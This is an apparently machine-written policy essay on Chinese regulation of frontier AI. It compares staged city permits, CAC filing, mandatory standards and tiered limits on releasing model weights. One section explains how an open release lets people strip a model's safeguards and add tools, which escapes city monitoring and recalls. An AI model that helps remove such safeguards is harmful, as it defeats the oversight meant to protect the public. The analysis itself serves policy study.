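The payment limit caps the losses from a bad update. If one made every agent pay the wrong person, 5,000 users could lose at most 5 million yuan in a day, and 50,000 users at most 50 million. The city could require insurance for that amount. The city has no similar cap on losses from leaked data, which is a good reason to give the agent access to as little data as possible.

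After 18 months, the city would have to close the trial, extend it once for six months, or recommend national rules. The city could recommend national rules only if the company had publicly explained every serious incident and a second city, with fewer engineers and less money, had repeated the trial with similar results. Without these exit criteria, a successful trial might continue as a local privilege.

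### The same permit after an open release

Suppose the company publishes the model's weights during the limited service. Anyone can then run a copy, so the cap of 5,000 users no longer limits how many people use the model. The copies send no records to Shenzhen. The city can still block them from its own website but not from others, and a repair reaches only those who choose to install it. If a modified copy robs a firm in Chengdu, it's possible that nobody will know whose model it was, let alone report the incident within an hour.

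After an open release, only the entry test still applies. It is the wrong test for this case because testers examined the agent with the company's safeguards and a short list of tools, and other people can remove those safeguards and add other tools. Before an open release, testers would have to assess what a skilled person could do with the model after changing it.

Hardware limits the danger somewhat. In the ChinaTalk discussion, the technology analyst Kevin Xu argued that running the largest models takes so much computing power that regulators should watch the few companies that can supply it. The host, Jordan Schneider, suggested that a criminal might manage with 20 smuggled Nvidia chips, but Xu thought it would take more. At four bits per weight, a model with three trillion weights, about the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, takes up 1.5 terabytes. Nineteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each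 could just hold it, with almost no memory left to run it. But Z.ai has also released GLM-5.3 Flash, whose 320 billion weights would fit on three such chips.

Most individuals could not run a large open model, but a well-funded criminal group probably could. Monitoring cloud providers would help only with groups that rent their chips rather than own them.

The staged approach can still be applied to access before the weights are released. Hospitals, banks and power companies could use the model first to find and repair flaws in their own software. Anthropic did something similar in 2026 through Project Glasswing with Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability. The length of each stage should depend on how much of the country's software has been repaired, and two weeks would rarely be enough.

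### Three routes to national rules

Widening the CAC's filing would require the fewest new institutions. Sheehan expects the CAC to add hacking tests to those it already requires, and a recent CAC campaign led MiniMax to add safeguards against writing malicious code. Concordia AI's newsletter reported in September that the CAC had flagged the risks of losing control of AI and of AI's use in biology. Compliance Week also expects Beijing to extend what it has already built. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that many Chinese experts regard the existing structure as fairly complete. Their view makes an extension more likely than a new system.

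But filing has become less demanding. Sheehan said that in 2023 companies held back models for three to six months and approvals were essentially licences, whereas now they are more like registration. The CAC would have to reverse that, require filings for more versions and find staff who can test for dangerous abilities. It would also have to cover models that companies use only internally.

City sandboxes could instead try out rules that national officials later adopt. The May opinions favour gradual deployment and mutual recognition of test results. They also seek "replicable and scalable deployment models", wording close to that of the vehicle pilots. This approach suits AI agents that work in local hospitals, transport systems or government offices, where a city has its own experts and controls the computers.

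The permit procedure suits general-purpose models badly, because AI companies can avoid a strict city without losing customers elsewhere. The opinions also place risky uses firmly under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and the national framework. In sensitive sectors, the cyberspace authorities and the relevant regulators decide where agents may operate and can require filing, testing and recalls. So far cities have mostly offered money, but if several began to publish incident data from agent trials, and ministries asked for reports on them, it would suggest that China was taking this route.

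Mandatory national standards with central testing would come closest to the new safety standard for cars. The May opinions support mandatory standards for agents in health care, transport, media and public security. Chinese standards officials published a third version of the national AI safety framework in September 2026, and a mandatory standard could make parts of it binding.

Central testing is the weak point. In February 2025 China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries. More than a year later, Sheehan still saw no Chinese equivalent of those institutes that had been building expertise in frontier risks. An association can bring researchers together but may lack the staff or authority to fail a model.

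Another difficulty is that AI models change every few months, while the binding safety standard for cars came years after the first road tests. A standard for AI could address this by setting the procedure, such as who tests a model, how much access testers get and what happens if the model fails, and letting regulators update the list of tests separately.

The CAC's filing system will probably expand first, followed by mandatory standards in a few sectors. A permanent national laboratory that could delay a model's release would be strong evidence that China had moved beyond filing. A serious incident could speed up that change, but it could also lead the security services to take control of the most capable models.

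### What analysts expect for the most capable models

Analysts of Chinese AI policy seem to have said very little for or against using vehicle permits as a model for AI. In the ChinaTalk discussion, Xu mentioned how Wuhan and Phoenix regulate robotaxis as a possible subject for talks between China and the United States, not as a model for AI. Analysts have argued much more about whether China will keep allowing open releases.

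Some Chinese scholars would sort models by risk. Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed that basic open-source technology should need only a filing, frontier technology should face a security assessment and export controls, and core technology that affects national security should generally stay closed. Huang Li would bar the release of weights that could help people make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Cheung and Wang think this kind of tiered system is gaining support, though it had not entered legislation by August 2026. A tiered system could fit any of the three routes, but it differs from the vehicle procedure at the top tier, where no amount of successful testing would lead to public release.

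Webster, who is more cautious, thinks Beijing has not settled the balance between openness and control, and will restrict open releases only when it sees risks that outweigh the benefits and that it cannot reduce in other ways. Officials may also believe that American companies, whose models are further ahead, will run into new dangers first and give China time to react, which would give them less reason to build a demanding permit in advance. Trivium China (2026) warns that foreign attackers without access to the best American models could use a powerful Chinese model against China.

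ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a July article with the same title as the discussion, gave staff members' differing estimates of what would happen when a Chinese company built a model as capable as Mythos. Schneider gave a 65 per cent chance to staged access, 20 per cent to release with little intervention and 15 per cent to the state keeping the model for itself. Two colleagues each gave staged access 45 per cent, and one of them thought release with little intervention equally likely. Irene Zhang thought the state keeping the model for itself was the most likely outcome, at 45 per cent.

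Xu had predicted that a government agency would start any staged scheme in China and choose who got access. The first public example came a month later, when Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3. By public accounts, the company itself started the scheme and set the two-week limit, and no regulator is known to have decided that two weeks was long enough.
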